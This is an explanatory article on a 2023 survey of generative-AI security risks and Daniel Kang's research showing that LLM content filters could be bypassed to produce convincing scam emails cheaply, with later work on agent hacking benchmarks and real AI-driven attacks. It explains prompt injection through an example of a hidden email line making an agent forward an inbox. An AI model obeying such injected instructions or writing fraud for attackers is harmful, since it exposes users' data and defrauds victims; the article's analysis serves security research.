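# Daniel Kang and the 2023 survey "Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI"

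## What is the survey, and how was it made?

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), by Clark Barrett, Brad Boyd and colleagues, is a survey of how attackers and defenders can use generative AI, with a list of research problems at the end. Generative AI means models that learn the patterns of their training data and produce new text, images, audio, video or code. The survey grew out of a one-day workshop at Google in June 2023. Its 23 authors include Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who gave a talk at the workshop.

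Fourteen of the 23 authors worked at the three institutions that organised the workshop: six at Google, six at Stanford University and two at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The other nine each came from a different institution: five universities, two companies (Truera and Aura Labs), the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. The names are in alphabetical order, so Barrett's place at the front and Kang's in the middle don't show who wrote what. Barrett and colleagues direct comments to Mihai Christodorescu and Khawaja Shams of Google and Somesh Jha of Wisconsin.

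### The workshop

The workshop took place on 27 June 2023, from nine to five, in Mountain View, California, and online. Attendance was by invitation only, as Google, Stanford and UW-Madison announced in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2023). A later paper by some of the organisers, also titled *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), mistakenly puts the event in July. The survey gives 27 June, and Google, Stanford and UW-Madison referred to a June meeting when they announced a second workshop for that October.

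The organisers put three questions to their guests:

1. How could attackers use generative AI?
2. How should security measures change in response?
3. Which current and emerging technologies deserve attention in the design of countermeasures?

None of these asks how likely a given attack is, or how much damage it would do. The survey does not estimate either.

### Publication and clearance

"Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 28 August 2023 and was last revised there on 29 December. *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, a journal of survey and tutorial articles, published it on 14 December in volume 6, issue 1, pages 1 to 52. Two of the survey's authors, Anupam Datta and Dawn Song, were on the journal's editorial board, which is common enough in a specialised field.

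The survey includes material that postdates the workshop. Barrett and colleagues mention a promise seven companies made in July 2023 to watermark their AI output, and they cite the US executive order on AI of 30 October. They kept adding material for some months, so a reader cannot always tell which points participants raised at the workshop and which a co-author added later.

The final version also carries a note that DARPA cleared it for release, almost certainly because Kathleen Fisher, the only author with a government affiliation, worked there. She had directed the agency's Information Innovation Office since May 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*. Defense Department rules call for a security and policy review before official information on military or national security matters is released to the public, according to a version of DARPA's *Public Release* archived in 2016.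 DARPA's own clearance instruction also covers academic papers and conference talks.

The clearance is evidence that a serving official took part in an official capacity and that the agency saw no security or policy reason to withhold the text, but it does not establish that DARPA commissioned the survey or agreed with it. That official was the only government participant among the 23 listed authors.

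### Dual use

The theme of the day was dual use, meaning that the same technology can be used for both good and harm. Barrett and colleagues take their formal definition from Wikipedia, which mainly contrasts civilian and military purposes, as with satellite navigation, but their own examples are broader.

The oldest example is ammonia. Once chemists could make it in bulk, farmers got modern fertiliser, but according to the survey, the same discovery also led to chemical weapons in the First World War. This is slightly inaccurate, because synthetic ammonia mattered to the war mainly as a raw material for explosives, though Fritz Haber, the chemist behind it, also led Germany's work on poison gas. Governments eventually responded to such dangers with treaties. The survey's examples are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

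The survey's two examples from computing, encryption and anonymity tools, are closer to the subject. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A hospital encrypts its stored records so that thieves can't read them. A criminal gang can run the same kind of algorithm over the hospital's files and demand money for the key, which is how ransomware works. Anonymity tools protect ordinary people online and also help attackers avoid detection. The harmful use in both cases doesn't depend on a flaw that an engineer could repair, because the technology is working as designed. A model that writes a persuasive business email raises the same difficulty, because a fraudulent email may differ from an honest one only in who sends it and why.

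It is less clear how much generative AI adds to existing dangers. In their invitation, the organisers (Google, Stanford and UW-Madison) wrote that attacks such as personalised fraudulent emails were already possible, and that what might change was their speed and scale. The survey describes new attacks as well as faster and more effective versions of old ones. If only the volume of attacks grows, defenders need more of the defences they already have, but new kinds of attack require new kinds of defence.

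A year later, two of the organisers had moved back closer to the first position. In *The Security Risks of Generative AI*, a report on a panel discussion, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2024) describe malicious actors who use the technology to improve and speed up their attacks. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that Fisher had led, said on the panel that some of the risk comes from the speed and scale at which things can go wrong.

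Barrett and colleagues expect "several years of unpredictability and uncertainty" while the tools and people's skill with them develop. They do not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end.

### Terms

Most of the survey is about large language models (LLMs), which are generative models trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

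Because an LLM is trained to predict the next token, and a likely continuation can be false, it can produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Predicting the next token is also a different objective from following a user's request "helpfully and safely", as Barrett and colleagues put it. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. The survey also covers diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

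An agent is an LLM connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps. Given a goal, the model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. By 2026 this had become a standard way to use LLMs. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) says generative AI applications let people do two things, chat with a model and create agents to act on their behalf. In mid-2023 agents were still a novelty, and the survey's fullest example of one is ChemCrow, an experimental system that could plan the synthesis of chemical compounds.

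Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. It is possible because an LLM receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from text it is only supposed to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model treats the line as a command and the agent has permission to send mail, the agent forwards the inbox. With a plain chatbot, the same trick produces only a bad answer, so much of the danger comes from the agent's tools.

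Barrett and colleagues use "agent" and "prompt injection" without defining them, presumably because they were writing for specialists. They do explain that an agent built from many parts gives an attacker many places to inject instructions, and that one failure can set off others.

### Five capabilities

Before they turn to attacks, Barrett and colleagues list five things that generative AI does well enough to matter to both sides.

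The first is targeted text. According to the survey, models can rival the best persuasive prose written by people, imitate a person's style, appear empathetic and refer to details of earlier correspondence. Clumsy English used to give many scams away, so this removes an old safeguard. The second is realistic images and video made to a user's specification, including convincing fakes of real people.

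The third capability is technical knowledge. Models can write and analyse source code and machine code, and can answer complex questions in fields ranging from biology and physics to law and defense tactics. According to the survey, the models of 2023 were "not flawless", but the ability to do even some of these tasks well was enough to change the situation. This capability bears most directly on computer security in the narrow sense, because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same work whether the finder means to exploit it or repair it.

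The fourth capability is summarising and paraphrasing. A model can reword a text while keeping its tone, meaning and intent, which helps an analyst with many reports to read, but also anyone who wants to disguise where a text came from. The survey returns to this second use when it discusses programs that try to recognise AI writing.

The last is persistence. People tire, and those who review disturbing material on social media may suffer psychological harm, whereas a model can carry on without loss of quality. Reviewing such material is a long series of short, separate judgements, so the example does not show that a model of that time could follow one long plan in which each step depended on the one before, as an agent would need to do to break into a computer network unaided.

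The list includes no test results, so it is best read as expert opinion on the state of the technology in 2023. It is still useful because many of the attacks and defenses in the survey rely on one of these five capabilities.

### What kind of evidence this is

Barrett and colleagues describe the attacks and defenses in the survey as those that speakers and panelists mentioned at the workshop. They don't call either list exhaustive or rank its items by importance. They did not conduct, or claim to conduct, a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search terms in advance, search databases and report what they included and left out. They also ran no experiments, and any figures in the survey come from earlier papers.

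The survey's authors wrote some of those earlier papers themselves. The survey discusses DetectGPT, a program for recognising AI-written text that one co-author, Eric Mitchell of Stanford, helped to create. It then explains that paraphrasing defeats DetectGPT, citing work that another co-author, Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, helped to write. This overlap is natural when the organisers of a meeting invite people to speak about their research, and here it brought together researchers who had worked on a defense and on an attack against it. It also made a topic much more likely to be included if someone at the meeting worked on it.

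Barrett and colleagues write in the conclusion that their viewpoint is "biased toward the speakers and attendees of the workshop". All 19 speakers and panelists became authors, so no outsider chose which of their points to include. Google hosted the event, employed about a quarter of the authors and sells generative AI, which are reasons to read any passage on what AI companies ought to do with care. The text hardly reads as promotion for the company, though, since Barrett and colleagues warn of power concentrating in a few technology giants and argue that developers should be legally liable for what their models do.

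Each attack in the survey is there because at least one well-informed person thought it worth raising in 2023, or because a co-author added it soon after. The attacks included were not necessarily common or likely to succeed, and readers can conclude very little from an attack's absence.

### How the survey is arranged

The journal version has seven chapters. It opens with a short introduction and the list of capabilities, followed by about seven pages on attacks and five on defenses. The research goals take up more space than the attacks and defenses together, with seven pages on short-term goals, which the authors thought achievable within one or two years, and nine on long-term goals. It ends with a brief conclusion and about fifteen pages of references.

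## What did Daniel Kang contribute?

Daniel Kang gave one of the workshop's nine talks, a half-hour session called "Exploiting programmatic behavior of LLMs for dual-use". Barrett and colleagues cite the paper behind the talk, Kang, Li and colleagues' *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023), as evidence that attacks have become cheap. Barrett and colleagues don't say who wrote which part of the survey, so anything more Kang contributed to the text is undocumented.

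### From the talk to the text

Kang spoke right after lunch. Nicholas Carlini of Google then gave a talk on how generative models might automate attacks, and a panel discussed which attacks generative AI makes easy. The survey cites Kang on a related subject, the low barrier to entry for attackers. According to Barrett and colleagues, a cyberattack used to take a great deal of human effort on language tasks, whereas generative AI allows "minimal human involvement, and nominal monetary costs". They cite the workshop version of *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, which Kang wrote with five co-authors. It was an oral presentation at a 2023 workshop on attacks against machine learning.

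It is reasonable to infer that Kang's talk contributed to this passage. Two of the points after the citation also appear in his paper: people without technical skills can now do things they couldn't do before, and the incentive to misuse models grows as the models improve. But Carlini and the panel discussed much the same subject that afternoon. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, who co-wrote both Kang's paper and the survey, also spoke at the workshop and could have supplied the citation.

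The survey's passage on spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for one particular person) is also close to Kang's work. But the passage has no citations, and Google, Stanford and UW-Madison had already used spear-phishing as an example in their invitation.

The link is clearer for some other speakers. Soheil Feizi's talk, "Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?", has the same title as a paper he co-wrote, which Barrett and colleagues cite at least eight times in their chapters on defenses and short-term goals. Florian Kerschbaum of the University of Waterloo spoke about watermarks for image generators, and the survey's long discussion of watermarks draws on his work. Ankur Taly of Google spoke about grounding, which means making a model's statements follow from a named, authoritative source. Grounding became one of the most detailed long-term goals in the survey. The chapter on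 attacks cites Kang's paper once. This suggests that Kang's work shaped a paragraph of the survey while Feizi's and Kerschbaum's shaped several pages, although citations are a crude measure because a co-author can draft a page without citing himself.

Kang was not an author of the paper that Christodorescu and colleagues wrote after the second workshop, in October 2023. Only five of the survey's 23 authors were, so not much follows from his absence.

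### How Kang came to the subject

Kang's earlier research aimed to make data analysis with machine learning easier for scientists and analysts. He explains why he changed direction in the University of Illinois article *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024). When ChatGPT came out, he said, it became apparent "that this will be a big deal for nonexperts".

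Kang moved quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He and his colleagues reported their findings to the company on 3 January 2023 and posted the paper on 11 February. He did not join Illinois until that August, although both the paper and the workshop programme list it as his university. By the time of the interview, he had moved on to testing whether agents could break into websites.

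### Models as programs

The "programmatic behavior" in the title means that LLMs trained to follow instructions can, like computer programs, carry out several steps in order and choose between actions depending on a condition. Kang and colleagues therefore treated the misuse of LLMs as a computer security problem. They found that OpenAI's content filters of the time did not reliably stop requests for scams and other harmful text, even after the company had updated its models in response to their report.

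They also give a theoretical reason to doubt filters that read a user's request before the model runs. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. More loosely, you often have to run a complicated program to learn what it does. If the same is true of LLMs, such a filter can't catch every harmful request.

This is an analogy, not a proof about chatbots. A chatbot's answer has a limited length, so a company can always let the model finish and inspect the result before the user sees it. Kang and colleagues therefore limit their point to filters that act before the model runs. The dual-use problem still makes inspecting the answer difficult, because fraudulent and honest emails can look alike. Kang and his co-authors hoped that later researchers would state exactly what they assume an attacker can do and then design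 defenses that hold against every such attacker, as engineers do for some kinds of protected computer memory.

### How convincing were the emails?

Kang and colleagues tested whether requests that get past a model's filter produce text good enough to be useful to a criminal. They used five scams chosen at random from a US government list: fake concert tickets, fake pandemic relief, a false investment, a lottery win and a request for gift cards. Five models each wrote ten emails for every scam, or 50 per model. The researchers then wrote a sceptical reply, based on federal advice about avoiding fraud, and had the model answer it. Three people gave each email two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how convincing it was and one for how logically consistent it was.

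ChatGPT scored 4.42 for its opening emails and 4.43 for its answers to the sceptic. The original GPT-3 (davinci), which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, scored 1.66 for its opening emails.

In another experiment, the same models wrote investment scams aimed at invented people, each with an age range, a gender and a misfortune, such as a car accident, a medical debt or a death in the family. Each model again wrote 50 emails, with three raters for each. ChatGPT scored 4.26 for personalisation and davinci 2.04.

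| Model | Convincingness, opening email | Personalisation | Convincingness, personalised email |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| text-ada-001 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| davinci | 1.66 | 2.04 | 2.01 |

The standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.14, so the gap between the top two models and the other three is far too large to be chance. OpenAI had trained text-ada-001, in the middle row, to follow instructions, but it was a small model and did little better than the models without this training. A model apparently needed both size and instruction training to write a good scam.

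Part of the gap is probably due to some models not attempting the task. The GPT2-XL sample that Kang and colleagues print drifts into advice on how to ask for tickets. A low score for such a response reflects a failure to follow instructions, which matters to a criminal but is different from writing a scam badly.

The ratings don't show that personal details make a scam more persuasive. ChatGPT's personalised emails scored lower for convincingness than its emails in the first experiment, but the personalised ones were all investment scams, while the first set mixed five kinds of fraud. Nobody compared a personalised and a generic version of the same email.

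The ratings have other weaknesses as a guide to how real victims would respond. The raters had no money at stake, and they read every email they were given, whereas a real message may sit unread in a spam folder. Most importantly, the comparison included no emails written by human scammers, so it shows that ChatGPT wrote better scams than older models did, but not whether it wrote better ones than a criminal could. Researchers later ran trials on real recipients.

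Two months after the paper, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that testing whether an AI-written email gets more people to respond misses the real risk, that one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once. On this view, the long conversation after the first email matters more than the email. Kang's experiment went one step in that direction by including the answer to a sceptic. By July 2026, researchers had built an agent that was better than a human at winning a target's trust, according to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026).

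### What does an email cost?

The cost estimate is the part of the paper that bears most directly on the survey's phrase "nominal monetary costs". For the human side, Kang and colleagues started from the lowest hourly wage for a call-centre worker in 2007, about $1.24, and adjusted it for inflation to $1.80. They took the length of a typical call, 200 seconds, as the time needed for one message:

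$1.80 × 200 / 3,600 = $0.10

This figure is low for a person. The example concert-ticket email has about 165 words, so to match it a worker would have to type roughly 50 words a minute without stopping to think.

Their appendix has a higher estimate. Writers who earned $16 an hour took about 15 minutes to write a 50-word summary, so each summary cost $4. Kang and colleagues assumed that spammers pay a fifth to a tenth as much for labour, which gives $0.40 to $0.80. They then lowered this to between $0.15 and $0.45 because emails are probably quicker to write, but they don't say how much quicker. Kang has also reached the same range by assuming five to fifteen minutes of work at $1.80 an hour.

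They based the machine's cost on the price of text-davinci-003, which was $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. Their average of $0.0064 per email implies a plausible length of 320 tokens, or roughly 240 words.

Their figure for ChatGPT is harder to follow. OpenAI had not yet published a price, so they used a public estimate of $0.0003 per token and arrived at $0.016 per email. But at that rate, $0.016 buys only about 53 tokens, or about 40 words, a quarter of the length of their example. An email of 320 tokens would cost $0.096, almost the same as the human's $0.10.

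The appendix covers only the human costs, and the abstract of the 2024 version does not explain the figure either. A price of $0.00005 per token would give exactly $0.016 for 320 tokens, so the most likely explanation is an error in the price or the multiplication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of a chat at "single-digit cents", but that range is too wide to show whether this explanation is right.

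The discrepancy stopped mattering soon after, when OpenAI set a price for ChatGPT and Kang recalculated the cost at $0.00064 per email, a tenth of the cost with text-davinci-003.

| Writer | Calculation | Cost per email |
|---|---|---|
| Person, lower estimate | 200 seconds at $1.80 an hour | $0.10 |
| Person, higher estimate | 5 to 15 minutes at $1.80 an hour | $0.15 to $0.45 |
| text-davinci-003 | 320 tokens at $20 per million | $0.0064 |
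| ChatGPT, as printed in February 2023 | about 53 tokens at $300 per million | $0.016 |
| ChatGPT, same price at full length | 320 tokens at $300 per million | $0.096 |
| ChatGPT, at OpenAI's later price | 320 tokens at $2 per million | $0.00064 |

The claim about cost also became stronger. The February 2023 abstract described the cost of machine-generated text as "likely lower" than that of human effort, and the version Kang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning workshop used the same wording. The headline of New Scientist's *ChatGPT Can Be Made to Write Scam Emails* (2023) already said that ChatGPT slashed scammers' costs. When the paper appeared in a conference volume, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2024) stated that the machine's text was 125 to 500 times cheaper than human effort.

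The figures from February 2023 can't produce that range. They make the model 6 to 70 times cheaper, depending on which human and machine estimates one pairs. With the later ChatGPT price, it is about 156 to 700 times cheaper, so the fall in price probably accounts for most of the change.

The basic conclusion doesn't depend on the exact price. At $10 per million tokens, a model would write a 320-token email for about a third of a cent. The price would have to rise to about $312 per million tokens, more than 150 times ChatGPT's $2, before the lowest-paid worker in Kang's comparison, at $0.10 per email, became cheaper.

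### What the estimate leaves out

Kang and colleagues estimated the cost of writing one more email after a scammer has found a prompt that works. They did not count the time spent finding that prompt, the loss of accounts that a company may close, or the work of checking what the model writes. The human estimate also omits some costs, such as premises and managers. Neither estimate includes the work of finding targets, delivering the messages or collecting the money.

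Barrett and colleagues therefore go somewhat beyond the evidence when they cite the paper in a passage about the cost of carrying out a cyberattack. Kang showed that persuasive text, one component of an attack, had become very cheap to produce. That matters most for frauds in which writing is much of the work, and much less for a break-in that depends on finding a flaw in a computer system.

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) gives a fuller analysis of a related problem, the production of propaganda. Musser accounts for unusable model output and considers whether monitoring by AI companies would deter propagandists. A model could still save them money even if it were fairly unreliable at producing usable text. This supports Kang's general conclusion through a different analysis, although propagandists and email fraudsters have different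 costs.

Real scammers have not always used generative AI for the task whose cost Kang estimated. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that most of the scammers it caught were using ChatGPT for simple jobs such as translation. Some gave it more complex work. One group, probably based in Cambodia, had ChatGPT invent biographies for fake investment experts, then pasted in what appeared to be messages from their targets and asked it to continue the conversation in character.

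## Which attacks and defenses does the survey describe, and which have appeared?

Barrett and colleagues describe four attacks that generative AI strengthens, four weaknesses in the models and seven defenses. All four attacks have since appeared in some form. The boldest forecast, that several LLMs could share the work of a break-in, was speculative in 2023. By late 2026 the UK's cyber security agency was warning organisations about attacks by AI agents.

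### The four attacks

Spear-phishing heads the list. Besides writing fluently, a model can take details from a person's social media posts and write a message around them.

The entry on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, is mostly about public disinformation. Barrett and colleagues include a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon and worry that such material will fill the news with deliberate falsehoods. They don't discuss private fraud there, although deepfakes soon became useful for that too.

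Guo, Potter and colleagues found that phishing and deepfakes made with AI were already happening on a large scale by 2025. Their paper, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), shares a co-author, Dawn Song, with the survey. They cite increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT. Those figures compare two periods, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Most AI-driven attacks on software, by contrast, still existed only in research.

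The third attack is breaking into computer systems, which the survey calls the "proliferation of cyberattacks". The last is the low barrier to entry, where Barrett and colleagues cite Kang's work on cheap scam emails. They also cite WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots sold to criminals, which fit the point well. Their other example, ChaosGPT, is weaker because it was an agent told to "destroy humanity" and came nowhere near doing so. The survey also counts the flood of AI-written answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as a denial-of-service attack. The answers did overwhelm the moderators, but most of the people posting them were probably trying to answer questions.

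### A phishing trial

Kang's 2023 experiment had no emails by human scammers to compare with the model's. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 participants into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email and counted how many people clicked the link.

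| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking its work | 56% |

The AI also researched each target, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Each group had about 25 people, so each of the higher rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. That is too wide to establish that AI and experts are equally good, but the gap between both of them and the generic email is too large to be chance. Part of that gap comes from personalisation, which the generic emails lacked. A click is also only the first step in a fraud, and nobody in the trial lost money.

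### Can several models share an attack?

Barrett and colleagues suggest that different LLMs could handle planning, reconnaissance, scanning, code execution, remote control and data theft. Their evidence was ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that had planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. This showed that an agent could plan a technical task and use tools, but not that it could break into a secured computer.

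Kang's group later built a test of that problem, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It uses 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, all published in May and June 2024 and rated critical. The agent attacks each application in an isolated environment and must achieve any one of eight goals, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. A program checks whether it succeeded. The agent receives the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" version of the test, but has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" version.

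Preparing the test was slow work. Setting up one application and reproducing its flaw took a person between 5 and 24 hours.

With five attempts at each task in the one-day version, a single agent succeeded on 2.5% of the vulnerabilities (one in 40) and a team of agents on about 13% (five in 40). The team also had better tools, so its advantage may not come from sharing the work.

An agent described in *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) later scored higher, solving between 25% and 45% of the tasks on a corrected version of CVE-Bench with four open-source models, which anyone can download and run. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original version. The newer models may also have seen descriptions of the 2024 software flaws used in the test during training, which would make it easier.

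Fan and colleagues also found that teams of agents did better than single agents with all four models, in both the one-day and the zero-day versions. But the researchers' own agent, which revises itself after a failure, beat the teams every time. It had an advantage, with up to 16 attempts at each task to the teams' four. Still, Barrett and colleagues were right that models could carry out several stages of an attack, though the division of labour they imagined seems helpful but not necessary.

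Because a web application is only one part of a company's network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole simulated networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step corporate attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for attackers.

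AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public would not get the same help from them.

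### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers were using agents by then, though with less impressive methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described these attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illicit resellers. One such program was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

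None of the exploited weaknesses was new. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without these tools, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later software might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is close to the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. In its review of the year, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects attackers to gain speed, scale and efficiency rather than new goals. Evidence from real attacks so far suggests that AI mainly accelerates existing crime. That can still be serious for an organisation that has left a known flaw unrepaired because nobody was likely to look for it.

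### The economics of an attack

Nicholas Carlini, who spoke after Kang at the workshop, later explained why neglected flaws might become more attractive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

Finding a flaw takes skilled labour whether a program has a thousand users or a million. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and treated every victim alike, for example by locking all their files and demanding a ransom. An attacker could put a lot of work into one rich target or use a crude attack on many people. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs could make it affordable to do both at once.

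Researchers gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 possible vulnerabilities, and people confirmed 19 of them, including three severe ones. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each severe vulnerability. If a criminal expects to make $1 from each victim, an attack that costs $1,000 to prepare needs more than 1,000 victims to make a profit, and none of these extensions has that many users. An attack that costs $90 to prepare needs only 91 victims.

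The $90 does not include the labour of checking 54 reports or turning a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues thought the method was still too expensive for criminals in 2025.

Their second example is about what a thief can do with stolen data. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, an LLM found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional program, and made fewer mistakes. The LLM search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional program. A more capable model also identified an employee's affair, which a blackmailer could use, but running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

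The argument depends on prices continuing to fall. Carlini and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords. The NCSC's report of cheap agents searching exhaustively for old weaknesses fits the first half of their argument, but it contains no evidence that criminals were tailoring blackmail to thousands of individual victims.

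### Four weaknesses of the models

Barrett and colleagues next describe faults in generative AI that an attacker might exploit. One is that models lack social awareness, as when Snapchat's chatbot gave a 13-year-old unsuitable dating advice about a 30-year-old. Another is that they hallucinate. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited six nonexistent cases. According to the survey, an attacker could trigger hallucinations to erode people's trust in a model.

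Data feedback loops arise because developers train models on text from the internet, which increasingly contains the output of earlier models. Errors and biases can pass from one generation of models to the next and grow. In the extreme case, known as model collapse, each generation reproduces less of the variety in the original human data. An attacker can also plant false material in the training data of future models, and may need only a small share of that data to do so effectively.

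Later work made collapse look more avoidable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the human training data, but not when the output was added to it. Adding is closer to what happens on the real internet, where older human writing remains available. Keeping the human data does not help against deliberate poisoning.

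The last weakness is unpredictability. Developers keep discovering abilities they did not design, so they can't test for every misuse in advance. Barrett and colleagues mention prompt injection here because an attacker who can insert instructions can change the task.

### Seven defenses

The survey's defenses are detectors, watermarks, code analysis, penetration testing, multi-modal analysis, personalised training and collaboration between people and AI. Multi-modal analysis means checking text, images and video together, since a picture in a false post may contradict its caption. The training is mainly meant to address the shortage of security professionals. In the survey's example of collaboration, people and models label data together and compare their answers, which is not aimed at any of the four attacks in particular.

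Barrett and colleagues don't match their defenses to their dangers. Doing so reveals several gaps:

| Danger | Closest defense in the list | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Detectors | Honest people also write emails with AI |
| Deepfakes | Watermarks, multi-modal analysis | A forger can use a model that adds no watermark |
| Cyberattacks | Code analysis, penetration testing | Someone still has to repair the flaws |
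| Low barrier to entry | None directly | More people can try the same attacks |
| Hallucination | None | Grounding appears only among the long-term goals |
| Prompt injection | None | Agents with access to private data stay exposed |

The gap in defenses is most surprising for prompt injection, because the survey twice names it as a danger. The survey's long-term goals include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which might catch some hidden instructions. But Barrett and colleagues propose these filters for harmful content and don't say how the filters would deal with an injection.

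### Code analysis and penetration testing

The defenses against break-ins have made the most visible progress. Barrett and colleagues begin their case for code analysis with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer every interesting question about what other programs do. Malware writers make the analysis harder by disguising their code, and defenders have to see through every disguise because an attacker needs only one that works. The survey's modest suggestion was to train LLMs to undo the disguises.

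Researchers soon found a broader use for LLMs in searching ordinary software for mistakes. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams built systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planted flaws make scoring easy but may differ from the mistakes programmers make, so the 18 real flaws are the more persuasive result.

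In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. That was out of date by August 2026, because OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). An attacker could have combined them to escape the browser's protections, and Google fixed the problem. OpenAI also found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database.

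The same model illustrates the dual-use problem. It completed 95% of a set of requests from security researchers, while the standard version of GPT-5.6, with its safeguards on, completed 1.5%. Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals also block most of this defensive work, so OpenAI makes a less restricted model for defenders.

Ordinary programmers have also begun to benefit. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's code-checking software had automatically marked over 500,000 findings as fixed, a count that depends on the software's own judgement, and that human reviewers had confirmed another 70,000. The effect is also visible outside AI companies. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in October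 2026.

Barrett and colleagues hoped that LLMs would do the routine work of penetration testing and leave the hardest problems to people. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found working examples but no evidence of wide adoption. A year later, the NCSC was worried about agents that came from this line of work. Their developers had built much of the software for authorised tests, and attackers had used it against other people's systems.

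### Who gains more?

Barrett and colleagues did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Guo, Song and their co-authors argue that attackers will gain more in the short term, partly because a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success. They argue that better testing and more secure design could later give defenders the advantage.

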